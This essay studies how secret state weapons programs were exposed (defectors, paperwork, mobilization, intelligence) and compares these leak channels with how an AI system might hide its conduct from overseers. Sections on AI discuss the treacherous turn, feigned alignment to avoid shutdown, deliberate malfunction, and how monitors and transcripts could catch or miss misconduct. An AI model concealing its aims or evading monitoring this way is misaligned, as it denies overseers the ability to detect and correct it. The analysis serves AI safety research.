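# Why secret state programs leak, and whether AI systems could hide better

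## What a covert program must hide, and how it gets out

A covert program is an organised effort that conceals its existence or its purpose from those who would try to stop it. States have run many of them, usually to build weapons that a treaty or a stronger rival forbade. Germany rearmed in secret in the 1920s, the Soviet Union made biological weapons for decades, and Israel built a nuclear reactor in the Negev desert with French help. All of these came out. (Any that never came out are missing from the list, so the known cases probably make secrets look leakier than they are.)

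AI safety researchers, who try to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, worry about a system concealing its conduct from the people who run it. The history of secret state programs is useful here because it is a long record of what hiding requires and where it fails.

### Why a weak party hides

An attempt to become strong is easiest to stop before it succeeds. Adolf Hitler made this point to his commanders on 3 February 1933, four days after becoming chancellor. According to one general's notes, which survive as *Hitler's Comments at a Dinner with the Chiefs of the Army and the Navy*, he said that the most dangerous time would be while Germany rebuilt its army, and that if France had statesmen, "she will not leave us time but will attack us".

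Suppose a finished program would do a rival 100 units of harm, and stopping it today would do the rival 10. The rival gains by acting once it thinks the program is more than 10 percent likely to be real. If the program grows until stopping it would do the rival 80 units of harm, the rival has to be more than 80 percent sure. Hiding the program keeps the rival's estimate low while the harm from stopping it rises.

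Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, modeled this situation formally. If the rival can see every military investment, peace prevails, because the threat of a preventive war deters the weaker state from arming. If investments can go undetected, the weaker state may be tempted to arm in secret and present the result as an accomplished fact. The rival knows this, so it may attack on suspicion alone, even if the weaker state has hidden the proof.

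The Israeli reactor near Dimona shows how much the timing of discovery can matter. Cohen and Burr (2015), who edited the declassified American documents on its discovery, date Israel's decision to 1955 and the secret agreement with France to 1957. The United States understood what was happening only in late 1960. Cohen and Burr argue that if it had found out a year or two earlier, pressure on France and on Norway, which supplied the heavy water, might have ended the project. Their claim is counterfactual, but Israel's leaders seem to have shared this view, since they aimed their secrecy mainly at the United States, the country best placed to stop them.

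### Four leak channels

A leak channel is a route by which a secret reaches outsiders. State programs have had four main ones.

A defector is an insider who knowingly gives the secret away. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician for nine years in the underground plant at Dimona, brought 60 photographs to the *Sunday Times* of London in 1986. American and British nuclear scientists questioned him closely and, according to MERIP's *Recipe for an Israeli Nuclear Arsenal* (1986), were convinced that Israel had built at least 100 nuclear weapons and possibly 200. Defectors also exposed the Soviet biological weapons program. The usual defence is compartmentation, giving each participant only the part of the secret that their job requires.

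Leaks through paperwork are the hardest for organisations to prevent, because they need records to function, above all financial ones. One example is MKULTRA, the subject of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Project MKULTRA, the CIA's Program of Research in Behavioral Modification* (1977). The director of the office responsible had the program's files destroyed when he retired in 1973. But in 1970 the budget section had sent its own copies of related papers to a records centre, where nobody thought to look. By the CIA's own account, those papers were missed both in the destruction and in a 1975 search for Senate investigators, and were found when an employee answering public records requests went through every listing. Accounts and files also exposed Germany's secret rearmament in the Lohmann affair of the 1920s.

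Mobilization means the people, materials and construction a program needs, which outsiders can notice without access to its secrets. In September 1960 the American ambassador to Israel and several of his staff flew by helicopter near Dimona, and one of them asked about the large building site below. Their host, a senior Treasury official, improvised, saying it was a textile plant. The area did have a textile plant, which made the story more plausible, but the story could not hide the site.

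The last channel is foreign intelligence. In 1962 the Soviet Union secretly shipped nuclear missiles to Cuba, and American spy planes detected five of the six launch positions, according to a Belfer Center study. If President Kennedy had bombed those five, the Soviets could have fired back from the sixth.

In practice, the channels overlap. Spy planes photograph construction, and intelligence officers recruit defectors. Distinguishing between them is still useful because a precaution against one may not protect against another.

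### Suspicion, exposure and reaction

"Exposure" here means the point at which outsiders obtain good evidence of a secret. They may have suspected it for years before then, and they may do nothing afterward.

Dimona slowly went through all three. In early 1958 the *Jerusalem Post* quoted a French minister saying that France was supplying Israel with uranium. The State Department asked its embassy to investigate, and an embassy officer went to see the chairman of Israel's Atomic Energy Commission, who said the minister did not know what he was talking about. The chairman also let slip that Israel planned an "experimental" reactor, which American analysts took for a small research reactor that the United States was providing. Someone then filed the embassy's report under research and development instead of nuclear energy, where a specialist might have found it. Cohen and Burr count this among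 the missed chances to discover Dimona early. The lead that finally worked came in the summer of 1960, from an American businessman talking to diplomats in Tel Aviv.

By December 1960, the evidence was good enough for an American intelligence committee to conclude that Dimona would include a plant for extracting plutonium and that the site was for weapons. The committee was right, but Burr and Cohen (2024), in *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons*, found that every later American intelligence report they know of treated the plutonium question as unsettled until the late 1960s.

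Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion told parliament that the reactor was exclusively for peaceful purposes. Eisenhower's officials privately doubted this and were angry, but they had only weeks left in office and did not want to quarrel with a friendly country, so they limited themselves to asking questions and pressing for visits by American scientists. Kennedy pushed much harder. Nixon eventually accepted Israel's nuclear status on condition that it stayed secret.

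Vanunu's evidence in 1986 was far better than anything Washington had in 1960, and *Israel's nuclear ambiguity* points out that it came from an identifiable source, but it changed even less. According to the Jewish Virtual Library, most Western governments did not want to press Israel on nuclear weapons while pressing it to give up territory, and the higher estimates of Israel's arsenal strengthened its deterrent. Secrecy had already protected the program through the period when exposure most threatened it, and by 1986 there was no easy way to stop it.

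### When the party that hides is an AI system

An AI model is a program made up of a very large set of numbers. A developer trains it by adjusting those numbers on data until the program turns inputs, such as questions, into useful outputs. The developer can run many copies at once. Each running copy, with its own conversation or task, is called an instance. An instance that acts over many steps using tools such as a browser or a command line is called an agent.

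Many models write out step-by-step text, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. The transcript is the complete stored record of one instance's inputs, chain of thought, actions and results. A monitor is a person or a program that checks transcripts, actions or network traffic for misconduct.

Some of the ways state secrets leaked also apply to AI systems, with little change. Transcripts serve as paperwork, and they accumulate automatically. Monitoring fills the role of foreign intelligence, with the large advantage that the owner of the computers usually runs it. If AI instances ever report on other instances, they would be the equivalent of defectors. Researchers can also use resampling, which has no historical counterpart because past human decisions can't be rerun. They run a model again from a chosen point in a transcript, often with the evidence changed, to see what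 it does differently.

A company can also suspend a model on much weaker evidence than a government would want before bombing a reactor. Suspending the model loses the company money, which may be reason enough to hesitate, but it does not risk a war, at least while the company still controls the model.

### The treacherous turn and the sordid stumble

The best-known account of why an AI might hide is the "treacherous turn", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*. In this scenario, an AI behaves cooperatively while it is weak, and more so as it gets smarter. Once it is strong enough, it strikes "without warning or provocation" and begins to remake the world according to its own values.

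In Bostrom's illustration, smarter machines cause fewer accidents for years, and people reasonably conclude that smarter means safer. Researchers then test a far more capable AI in a sandbox, a closed environment where it can do no damage. It cooperates, the results are as good as they could be, and they let it out. But an AI with good values and an AI waiting for its chance would both have passed, so the good record, though real, is not enough to distinguish them.

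An AI might also deceive its makers for reasons other than protecting itself. Bostrom imagines one that expects to be replaced by a successor with similar goals. It might malfunction on purpose, in a reassuring way, so that the engineers draw the wrong lesson and trust the next system more. In another version, an AI built to make its sponsor happy has nothing to hide at first, because it pursues that goal by being helpful. Later it becomes clever enough to see that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better, and it hides the idea if it cannot yet get away with acting on it. Inspecting the AI before it had this idea could not have revealed a plot, because none existed yet.

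*Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* (Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy, 2017) breaks the hypothesis into stages. At low intelligence, the AI's values differ from human ones, but this has no effect because the AI can do only simple tasks. At an intermediate level, it works out that people would reprogram it or shut it down if they knew about the difference, and it successfully pretends to share their values. At a high level, it takes control.

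The AI researcher Ben Goertzel challenged the intermediate stage in *Infusing Advanced AGIs with Human-Like Value Systems* (2016). The paper starts from a premise that Bostrom accepts, that human values are a complicated set of judgements that depend on one another and on culture. Goertzel reasons that a learner with limited resources should find it much easier to acquire such values than to learn to fake them. He notes that people who live for years in a foreign culture often end up adopting it sincerely, and that "maintaining a web of lies rapidly gets very complicated". A young AI with bad values would therefore probably do something visibly wrong before it had learned both that people object and how to cover it up. Baum and colleagues named this outcome the sordid stumble.

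The claim covers only systems that grow from below human level to human level, whose teachers instil human values consistently and in real situations, and that have little computing power beyond what their tasks need. The last condition looks fragile, because a model that can write pages of reasoning before it acts has room to plan a deception, although the plan may then appear in its transcript.

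Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Entangled Truths, Contagious Lies* supports Goertzel's premise about lies, even though Yudkowsky is among the most insistent in warning about the danger of AI. It argued that facts are so connected that nobody short of a god can tell a perfect lie without risk. Those who fear a treacherous turn answer that an AI gains the ability to deceive along with its other abilities. *Smart AIs Spot Lies and Opportunities*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, gives the example of an AI that can cut a needless middleman out of a delivery network and can use the same skills to get around an overseer who slows it down. The Alignment Forum's article *Treacherous Turn* adds that a great many tasks reward being more capable, but few reward having exactly the goals of a human.

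Much of this disagreement depends on how many lies the AI has to tell. An AI that only waits needs one, about its motives, because the work it does in the meantime is honest and contradicts nothing. An AI that acts, say by copying files it should not have or tampering with a test, needs more, because each act leaves traces that its later statements have to fit. Bostrom's sandboxed AI has to hide its disposition but hardly any activity. No state that wanted a bomb was ever in that position, because it had to build physical facilities such as reactors. Goertzel's objection therefore seems weak against an AI that only waits, but much stronger against one that makes preparations.

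How hard people look also matters. Baum and colleagues point out that even a clumsy deceiver can succeed if overseers aren't trying to catch it, and a skilled one can fail if they are.

### Four points of comparison

Cases as different as a navy's secret accounts and a misbehaving software agent can be compared on four measures: how many know the secret, what records the work leaves, how large its physical footprint is, and who is watching. The Soviet operation in Cuba, code-named Anadyr, illustrates all four. Hansen (2002) describes it in detail in *Soviet Deception in the Cuban Missile Crisis*.

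Five officers were at the centre of the planning. The force in Cuba eventually reached about 41,900, but people could take part without knowing the plan. The planners told the troops only that they were going somewhere cold, and issued skis and fleece-lined parkas to match. Ships' captains learned their destination in the Atlantic, when they opened a sealed envelope. For an AI system, the equivalent count is the number of instances, and it is far from obvious whether a thousand copies of one model count as a thousand people who know or as one.

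The planners kept records to a minimum. A colonel with good handwriting wrote out the proposal by hand so that no secretary would see it. Couriers carried every message about the deployment because the planners did not trust even coded signals. Captains had orders to destroy their instructions after reading them. But missing records can also be a clue. Clark (2021) describes how American analysts in 1961 had already grown suspicious of Soviet ships bound for Cuba because their cargo manifests were blank.

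Discipline could not reduce the operation's physical footprint. The cargo left from eight Soviet ports and arrived at eleven in Cuba. Soldiers travelled below deck in heat of 120 degrees Fahrenheit or more, and the missiles moved inland by night, but people still saw long convoys on the highways and crowds of young Russians in checked shirts sightseeing in Havana. An AI system needs no ports, but it uses computing power and network connections, and someone monitoring either could detect that use.

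The United States had many people watching Cuba, and they had plenty of evidence. Cuban intelligence had intercepted about 17,000 letters that mentioned the Soviet troops and missiles. In late September it let them go through to Miami, counting on the CIA to dismiss them as more émigré rumour, which it did. The first missiles had landed on 8 September. According to War on the Rocks' *Discovering Soviet Missiles in Cuba*, American intelligence discovered them after they had been on the island for five weeks.

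## Germany in the 1920s: secret rearmament exposed by its own paperwork

After Germany lost the First World War, the Treaty of Versailles limited its army to 100,000 men and banned submarines and an air force. Allied inspectors stayed in the country to check compliance. The Reichswehr, the armed forces of the new republic, still evaded the treaty, often by paying private firms to do the forbidden work, some of it abroad. Two of these arrangements were exposed, one in December 1926 and the other in August 1927, and in both cases the exposure began with a company that was losing money.

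### An aircraft maker who could not sue

In 1921 the Junkers works in Dessau was the only German aircraft manufacturer able to resume large-scale production. The Reichswehr wanted an air force, the Soviet government wanted help with its army, and the inspectors could not see what happened in Russia. *The Russian Face of Germany* (1932), by the British journalist Melville, describes in detail what followed. Melville wanted to alarm British readers and relied heavily on German Social Democratic publications, so the book's totals deserve some caution, but later German research supports its outline.

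Two Junkers representatives and two officers travelled to Russia in December 1921, and the firm set up a factory at Fili, near Moscow. According to German press reports that Melville collected, the first agreement called for 300 aircraft a year, 240 of them for Germany. The firm received 21 million gold marks to finance the venture.

The factory lost money, which Melville blames mainly on its managers, former officers who despised commercial calculation. It also lost money because the Reichswehr wanted every aircraft it made and the Russians were reluctant to part with them. The defence ministry then began to subsidise Junkers's competitors.

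Hugo Junkers had signed away his right to take disputes with the government to court, presumably because no judge could hear a case about a factory that broke the peace treaty. Disputes went instead to arbitration panels of government ministers, who would not meet his claims. In 1925 the government paid 18 million marks toward his losses, on condition that he give up 80 percent of the shares in his airline. By the spring of 1926 the Dessau works was another 18 million marks in debt. Junkers then set out his case in a confidential memorandum that gave precise details of the secret work in Russia, and copies reached members of parliament. The pleadings, expert opinions and memoranda from the dispute filled 22 folders, which survive in the Deutsches Museum's *Schriftsätze, Gutachten und Denkschriften* (1925).

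Junkers seems to have meant the memorandum as leverage, and it partly worked. Melville reports that it helped push the government into paying the remaining debts. Pressure from abroad also helped. Britain and other Western powers had learned of the Russian factories months before any newspaper printed the story, and during talks in Paris on aircraft construction they demanded guarantees against a repetition.

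Ordinary workers also used the secrecy as leverage. The Reichswehr ran its Russian business through a front company called GEFU, from the German for "Society for Promoting Industrial Enterprises". GEFU also handled the pay of German workers at a poison gas plant in Samara province. Their contracts bound them to silence, but when their wages fell behind, they threatened to sue, and GEFU paid because it feared a political scandal.

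GEFU's bank accounts were another weakness. Every week or two it sent hundreds of thousands of dollars to Moscow through ordinary banks. Rumours about the accounts reached Berlin in March 1926, so GEFU moved the money into a lieutenant colonel's supposedly personal account. In May GEFU closed and a new company took over its affairs. In December the Social Democratic politician Künstler produced evidence of the transfers anyway.

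By then the Junkers memorandum was close to an open secret. Biedermann (1926), in *Seeckt's Red Reichswehr*, an article for a small communist party hostile to Moscow, said it had been available for three quarters of a year. A columnist in the magazine *Die Weltbühne* complained that pacifists were shrugging off the subject because every politically educated person had the memorandum in a desk drawer. Printing its contents was still risky, as German courts tried people for treason for writing about secret rearmament. When the press discussed Junkers's finances that spring, it had alluded only cautiously to Russia.

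### Two weeks in December

The *Manchester Guardian*, as an English newspaper, was harder to silence. On 3 December 1926 it published a report by its Berlin correspondent, Frederick Voigt, on cargoes of munitions from Russia, the Junkers agreement, and plans for chemical plants that would make poison gas for Germany and Russia. A second article three days later gave details of the Junkers plant in Moscow. The Social Democratic newspaper *Vorwärts* took up the story on 9 December, according to Far Outliers' *Russo-German Rearmament, 1926* (2024), an excerpt from Frank McDonough's history of the Weimar Republic.

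The Social Democrats had their own sources in the port of Stettin, dockers who had unloaded artillery shells shipped from Russia. The dockers admitted they were paid extra to promise secrecy. According to Melville, they received 40 marks a day, when the normal wage was between 7.50 and 9.75. They lived on board the ships for the three weeks the job took. Such high pay may keep the recipients quiet, but it gives everyone else on the docks a reason to ask questions, and the dockers' union committee did. The foreman answered that it was a government affair. Some of the men had deliberately broken cases open to see what was inside, and one later told Künstler, "All this mystery seemed to us so ridiculous."

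On 16 December Philipp Scheidemann, a leading Social Democrat, made the charges in the Reichstag, the German parliament, where members could not be prosecuted for what they said. The Press Association's *Secret Arming*, a cable report from Berlin, describes howls of "traitor" and a walkout by the Nationalists. Scheidemann spoke of officers travelling on false passports and named ships that had brought shells from Leningrad. Chancellor Wilhelm Marx denied the allegations but declined to answer the speech in detail, saying it concerned past events. A Communist speaker, whose party had reason to protect the Soviet Union, denied any dealings between the German and Soviet armies. The next day the Reichstag passed a motion of no confidence by 249 votes to 171, and the government fell.

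That vote is easy to overinterpret. The Nationalists, who had walked out on Scheidemann the day before, voted with the Social Democrats because they wanted seats in the next government. Otto Gessler, the defence minister whose removal the Social Democrats had demanded, kept his post for another year. According to *The Weimar Republic*, an online history, the speech turned both moderates and the right against the Social Democrats, because moderates also rejected the treaty.

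The cooperation with Russia survived Scheidemann's speech. The air force general Helm Speidel, who took part in the cooperation from 1927 to 1933, published his recollections in 1953 as *Reichswehr und Rote Armee*. In the preface, the editor compares the speech with what historians had since learned and finds that many of its details were right or half right. He also concludes that the debate changed the pace of the army's Russian policy but nothing in principle. A month after the speech, the Allies withdrew their inspectors from Germany as part of a reconciliation that was already under way.

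In October 1928 Künstler gave *Vorwärts* letters about the Junkers works and the key to the code used in the letters. In the code, "the firm N.N." meant the Junkers firm, "the Special Group" meant the defence ministry, and "cases" meant aeroplanes. According to the Dominion's *Germany and Soviet* (1928), nationalist newspapers called the disclosures ancient history and accused Künstler of treason for making them.

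Speidel recalled that the people running the program continuously and systematically destroyed most of its documents. But the ministry could destroy only its own files, and the memorandum belonged to Junkers, who had good reason to keep it. The CIA's budget section had similarly kept its copies of the MKULTRA papers.

### Captain Lohmann's black funds

The navy also had secret money, "black" funds reserved for clandestine purposes. In early 1923, Captain Walther Lohmann received full charge of them. He ran the Naval Transport Division, an office concerned mainly with logistics, and had won the trust of the navy's commander in chief, Admiral Paul Behnke. The CIA's *The Lohmann Affair*, an article based largely on captured German files, describes what happened to the money. It opens by comparing the navy's financing, cover devices and risks of exposure with those of intelligence operations,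 which explains the agency's interest in the case.

At least $25 million for the navy's rearmament came from the sale of warships and submarines that the Allies had ordered Germany to scrap. Another $2.5 million was the navy's share of money that the Reichstag had approved during the French occupation of the Ruhr in 1923. About $2.25 million came from other sources.

A single inspector, chosen by Lohmann, audited all this. He could catch sloppy bookkeeping and ordinary waste, but he had no authority to question whether a payment was wise or even valid, and he could not block any project Lohmann wanted to support. Behnke and Gessler seem to have let Lohmann do as he wished, and even the navy's commander in chief did not know about some of the projects.

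For a while this worked well. With subsidies from Lohmann, three German shipyards ran a submarine design bureau in the Netherlands, which kept in touch with naval headquarters through a dummy firm called Mentor Bilanz. In 1926 Lohmann arranged for a Spanish yard at Cadiz to build one of the bureau's designs. He subsidised the aircraft makers Heinkel, Dornier and Rohrbach and bought another outright, to test "commercial" aircraft that closely resembled foreign fighters and bombers. A flying service he financed trained a dozen young naval officers a year. Most of the money passed through a Berlin bank, the Berliner Bankverein, in which he had bought a controlling interest in 1925. According to the CIA article, the submarine and aircraft projects were mostly sound, and important for what Germany built later.

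By about 1926 the funds were running low, and Lohmann decided that business profits could replace them. One company tried to raise sunken ships by surrounding them with ice, and another tried to make motor fuel from potatoes. The Berliner Bacon Company was meant to take the British bacon market from the Danes, and the plan was that its fast refrigerator ships could also carry troops in wartime. The company was bankrupt by the middle of 1927.

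Lohmann's worst investment was in Phoebus, the third-largest film producer in Germany. He began to subsidise it in 1924 on condition that it made patriotic films, and he also hoped to use its foreign offices for spying in countries where Germany could not post a naval attaché. The company had capital of about $1 million, and Lohmann gave it more than $2.5 million over three years. Phoebus in turn paid his friend Else Ektimov 1,000 marks a month for a job with no duties.

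Captain Lohmann told his superiors about only one of five grants to Phoebus. It was a bank loan of March 1926 that needed a government guarantee. To get their signatures, he told them that another firm, Lignose, had also guaranteed the loan and would bear any loss. He did not mention that he had paid a Lignose official $2,500 and promised in writing that Lignose would never have to pay. In early 1927 he arranged two more guaranteed loans and signed for the German state himself. The government did not know about these debts, but the lender had papers that proved them.

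### The scandal Wenkel found

Kurd Wenkel wrote about finance for the *Berliner Tageblatt*, a respected liberal daily, and had been following the decline of the German film industry. In 1927 Phoebus failed to hold its annual shareholders' meeting or publish a financial report. By mid-July Wenkel suspected that the company had official support. He then met Isenburg, a former director who had resigned in disgust the year before. Isenburg knew about the guaranteed loans and Ektimov, and told Wenkel everything, apparently out of spite. Wenkel checked the story independently and published it on 8 and 9 August.

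Isenburg was a kind of defector, but from Phoebus rather than the navy, and he had improper loans to reveal. Probably no one would have listened to him if Wenkel had not already taken an interest in the company's finances.

Wenkel mistook the subsidies for an attempt by the navy to strengthen the political right. He mentioned a boatyard that had received money, but only as an example of help for industries that might be useful in war. He also named the Berliner Bankverein. Anyone who had followed that lead could have uncovered most of Lohmann's work, because the bank had paid for it. The bank's private shareholders might even have helped, since they were angry that the bacon company's failure had hurt the value of their stock.

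Nobody followed the lead. The government suspended Lohmann, pressured the *Tageblatt* to silence Wenkel, and spoke privately to party leaders. Two radical journals kept writing until October but lacked sources in the navy. When the government had to ask the Reichstag for money to cover the Phoebus loans, it first announced the resignations of Gessler and of the navy's commander, Hans Zenker, and the debate never seriously addressed why a naval officer had been financing films. One Communist deputy, Ernst Schneller, correctly charged that Lohmann was involved in building submarines in Spain. He also claimed that Germany's former enemies were helping, in preparation for a joint capitalist attack on the Soviet Union, and the mainstream German newspapers printed none of it.

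Foreign newspapers missed the treaty violation as well. The American embassy sent only short reports and showed little curiosity about Lohmann's motives. German foreign ministry files contain no record of a conversation about it with the British or French embassy. The CIA article concludes that either British and French intelligence had failed or, more probably, their governments chose to ignore the violation. The second explanation fits how those governments handled the Junkers factories, which they had known about and dealt with quietly. It is still an inference from a lack of records, because the article was written without access to the British and French diplomatic reports.

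Outsiders can therefore find real evidence of a secret and still misread it. Wenkel knew how to recognise a bad loan, and that is what he saw. A monitor checking an AI agent's transcripts for one kind of misconduct could make a similar mistake and record a step in something larger as a minor offence.

### Why secret organisations keep accounts

Lohmann had a weak auditor, and GEFU had bank accounts and letters. Terrorist groups also keep records, though they have at least as much to fear from them. The political scientist Jacob Shapiro studied why in *The terrorist's dilemma* (2013).

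Many terrorist groups keep a surprising number of records. *The Business Habits of Highly Effective Terrorists* (Shapiro, 2013) reports that members of Italy's Red Brigades recalled spending more time accounting for their activities than training or preparing attacks. Al Qaeda in Iraq kept spreadsheets of salary payments to hundreds of fighters. In the 1990s, an al Qaeda commander in a dispute with an explosives expert complained that the man had not handed in receipts for a family trip.

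Coordination accounts for part of this. Gerry Bradley, who commanded Irish Republican Army units in Belfast in 1973, required daily reports on planned operations so that units would not get in each other's way. AI agents that split a job leave each other written messages for much the same reason.

Shapiro puts more weight on control. Leaders have to rely on people they can't watch, who may want something different. These people may pocket the money, or carry out an attack that turns the public against the cause. An illegal group can't sue them or call the police, as a business could, so it uses receipts, reports and payrolls to keep track of what they do. Intelligence agencies can intercept or seize these records. Leaders therefore give up some secrecy to get some control, and those who want more secrecy have to trust their subordinates more.

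The Junkers dispute fits this well, although there the subordinate wrote the damaging document. Because the ministry had kept the contract out of the courts, Junkers had no legal way to press his claim, so he wrote down the secret and let politicians read it.

Lohmann's superiors chose secrecy and trust over control almost completely, and the result was a scandal. A stronger auditor would have questioned why the navy was funding a bacon-curing business. Because nobody could challenge his spending, Lohmann put money into one failing business after another. Each had shareholders, lenders or former directors who kept their own papers and were not subject to naval discipline. Loose control therefore did not limit the number of records, and it left them with people who had lost money and had no obligation to the navy.

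This is consistent with Shapiro's argument that uncontrolled subordinates do damage. But in Shapiro's examples they mostly hurt the cause, through violence that drives away supporters, while Lohmann's freedom damaged the secrecy it was supposed to protect. If Lohmann's case is typical, a covert program can leak because of too little accounting as well as too much.

The German cabinet drew a similar lesson. It began a series of meetings on the affair in November 1927 and set up a "Supervisory Commission for the Secret Tasks of the Armed Forces". The heads of the army and navy, the finance minister and the president of the national audit office sat on the commission and had to approve every clandestine project. The navy put its secret money into a separate "B" budget under a regular budget officer, who could not start or direct projects. Illegal spending rose from $1.7 million in 1928 to $5.25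 million in 1933, the year Hitler took power, and the CIA article finds no further abuse like Lohmann's.

The article also says that these later operations were considerably larger than Lohmann's. Its own figures make that doubtful, at least in money, because he had almost $30 million for about four and a half years, or more than $6 million a year. But a good part of that went into films and bacon, so the navy may well have got more rearmament from the later operations for less money. The figures do show that secret spending tripled under closer supervision without another scandal like the one over Phoebus.

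Better accounting was probably not the only reason. Before the scandal, Lohmann had been hiding some of his work from his own government as well as from the Allies. According to an outline of the navy's own history of the period, in the Nuremberg trial transcript published by PHDN (1945), the navy armed "behind the back" of the government and the legislature until the Lohmann case. From 1928 it had the government's tacit approval and hid only from the legislature. The finance minister now sat on the commission, so the navy did not need to deceive him.

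Records also became much safer to keep after the Allied inspectors left on 31 January 1927, because no foreign official then had the right to enter a German ministry and search its files. A terrorist group, by contrast, takes a risk in keeping spreadsheets because its enemies raid houses and seize computers. An AI system that wanted to hide its conduct would be closer to the terrorists' position, and in one respect worse off, because its transcripts are normally stored on machines that belong to the people it is hiding from.

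The Allies captured the German navy's files only when Germany lost the Second World War. On 27 November 1945, the outline of the navy's history came before the court at Nuremberg. It described Captain Lohmann's activities as a foundation for the rapid rebuilding of the fleet from 1935.

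## The Soviet biological weapons program: exposed by defectors

The Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention of April 1972, which banned countries from developing, producing or stockpiling germ weapons. Unlike the treaty that Germany evaded in the 1920s, the convention had no foreign inspectors. Britain's draft had provided for on-site inspections, but the text that the Americans and Soviets negotiated left them out. At the end of 1971, a few months before the signing, the Communist Party's Central Committee had approved a massive expansion of the Soviet program. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg 2014), a paper submitted to the US Congress, gives these dates and draws on the 2012 history that Leitenberg wrote with Raymond Zilinskas.

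The treaty took effect in March 1975, and the program violated it from then on. Western governments did not get good evidence of this until October 1989, when the director of one of the program's institutes defected.

### A civilian front

In 1973 and 1974 the Soviet leadership created the organisation later known as Biopreparat. It passed for a branch of the civilian drug and biotechnology industry, but its main purpose was to hide weapons work that the Ministry of Defence had until then done in its own laboratories. Christopher Davis, who worked on the subject for British defence intelligence, describes its size in *Nuclear blindness* (1999). It had 52 sites, and civilian work never made up much more than 15 percent of the activity at any of them. At its height it probably employed at least 50,000 people, and the ministry's own laboratories employed another 15,000.

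A review in Strategic Studies Quarterly of Leitenberg and Zilinskas's history also gives a total of 65,000. But the journalist Mark Urban put Biopreparat's staff at only 25,000 in *The Cold War's Deadliest Secret* (1993), so its size is uncertain by a factor of two. All these numbers are poor guides to how many people could have exposed the program, because they include many who had little to reveal. Some of the 52 sites were workshops and garages, and according to the Federation of American Scientists only 1,000 to 2,000 of Biopreparat's scientists were experts on deadly pathogens.

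Kanatjan Alibekov, now known as Ken Alibek, became Biopreparat's first deputy chief in 1988. His memoir *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999) describes the everyday precautions. Alibek was an army colonel but never wore his uniform, and he carried two identity documents, one identifying him as a civilian employee. The headquarters was in a vodka merchant's old mansion on a Moscow side street, and its official name, the Main Directorate of the Council of Soviet Ministers, did not reveal its purpose. Alibek never told his driver what the meetings at army headquarters were about, but supposed the man drew his own conclusions from what he overheard.

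Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad from the mid-1970s, told Urban that nobody ever directly explained the institute's purpose to him. He worked it out from top-secret papers he received as director. He learned that the work broke a treaty only after he defected. He had to know about the weapons to do his job, but compartmentation still kept him from learning the fact most likely to make a scientist object.

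Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, found that even Biopreparat's managers were not cleared to know about high-level policy. They picked up some of it anyway from military scientists who talked while working or relaxing with them. Alibek did so during a smoking break in a meeting with three colonels, and thought such moments more informative than a month of memos.

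The program also had to maintain its cover stories. The World Health Organization allowed only two places to keep smallpox virus, one in Atlanta and one in Moscow, but a Biopreparat institute in Siberia was working with the virus anyway. In Frontline's interview *Dr. Kanatjan Alibekov*, Alibek recalls visiting the health minister several times to ask for the Moscow stock to be moved to Siberia. The main reason was to give the institute an official explanation for the work it was already doing.

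### Sverdlovsk, 1979

In April and May 1979, an anthrax outbreak killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million in the Urals. Anthrax is mainly a disease of livestock, and people can catch it from infected meat. It was also known as a potential biological weapon, and the city had a secret military laboratory, Compound 19. People from the program later explained that maintenance staff there had failed to replace a filter, letting spores escape through a vent.

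The authorities blamed meat. Newspapers and posters warned against uninspected meat, and officials at highway checkpoints seized and burned it. The KGB, the Soviet security service, confiscated the hospital records.

The story reached the West through émigrés. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) collects the declassified American reports. In October 1979 the CIA had an émigré's account of 40 to 60 deaths after an accident at a germ warfare institute in Sverdlovsk, but judged the evidence insufficient. Early the next year a Russian-language paper in Frankfurt printed more details. Analysts went back to satellite images and intercepted signals from spring 1979 and found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, and a visit to the city by the defence minister. By then a CIA memorandum called the evidence for a weapons accident circumstantial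 but "compelling".

American intelligence never accepted the meat story after that, but many scientists found it plausible, above all Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons and whom the CIA had asked for advice. In Statecraft's *How to Catch a Lab Leak*, Meselson explains that he was persuaded mainly by the timing of the cases. Textbooks gave anthrax an incubation time of five to seven days, but people in Sverdlovsk kept falling ill for six weeks. A cloud of spores would have passed in a day, so the later cases seemed to fit bad meat, which people could have kept in refrigerators and eaten weeks later. Meselson also learned of an American physicist who had lived in Sverdlovsk at the time and driven his children to school there without noticing anything unusual.

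The intelligence agencies had also damaged their own credibility by accusing Soviet allies of using a poison called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, a charge that scientists, including Meselson, helped discredit. In 1988 Soviet doctors came to the United States and presented 96 cases, 79 of which they attributed to eating meat. Meselson called their account "completely plausible" and told a Senate hearing the next year that the evidence supported it. In the Statecraft interview, Meselson remembers having no firm belief either way and thinking that only a visit could settle the matter. The Senate testimony seems to have gone further. But Meselson had been asking to visit since the early 1980s, and Soviet officials kept refusing.

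Meselson finally reached Sverdlovsk in June 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. His team started from a list of 68 dead that the government had compiled from KGB records to compensate the families. They visited relatives, read gravestones and asked where each victim had been in the first week of April. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, *Science*, 1994) reports that of 66 patients whose home and workplace the team could establish, 60 had lived, worked or attended army classes in a strip about four kilometres long, running south from Compound 19 to the edge of the city.

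Five of those 60 lived and worked outside the strip and had entered it only for reserve training at the army base next to Compound 19. Their classes began on the morning of Monday, 2 April. Between then and the first recorded illness, the wind blew along the strip only on that Monday. The team found older research showing that inhaled spores can take weeks to cause illness, which explained the late cases.

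Part of the proof had been in print since 1980, when Soviet journals supported the meat story by reporting real anthrax deaths among livestock and naming the villages. Meselson found the villages on a map at the time and noticed that four of them lay in a straight line, but thought a highway might explain it. In 1994 all six affected villages turned out to lie along the line of the wind from Compound 19. The people who wrote the cover story had used true facts to make it convincing, without realizing that the villages' locations were evidence against it.

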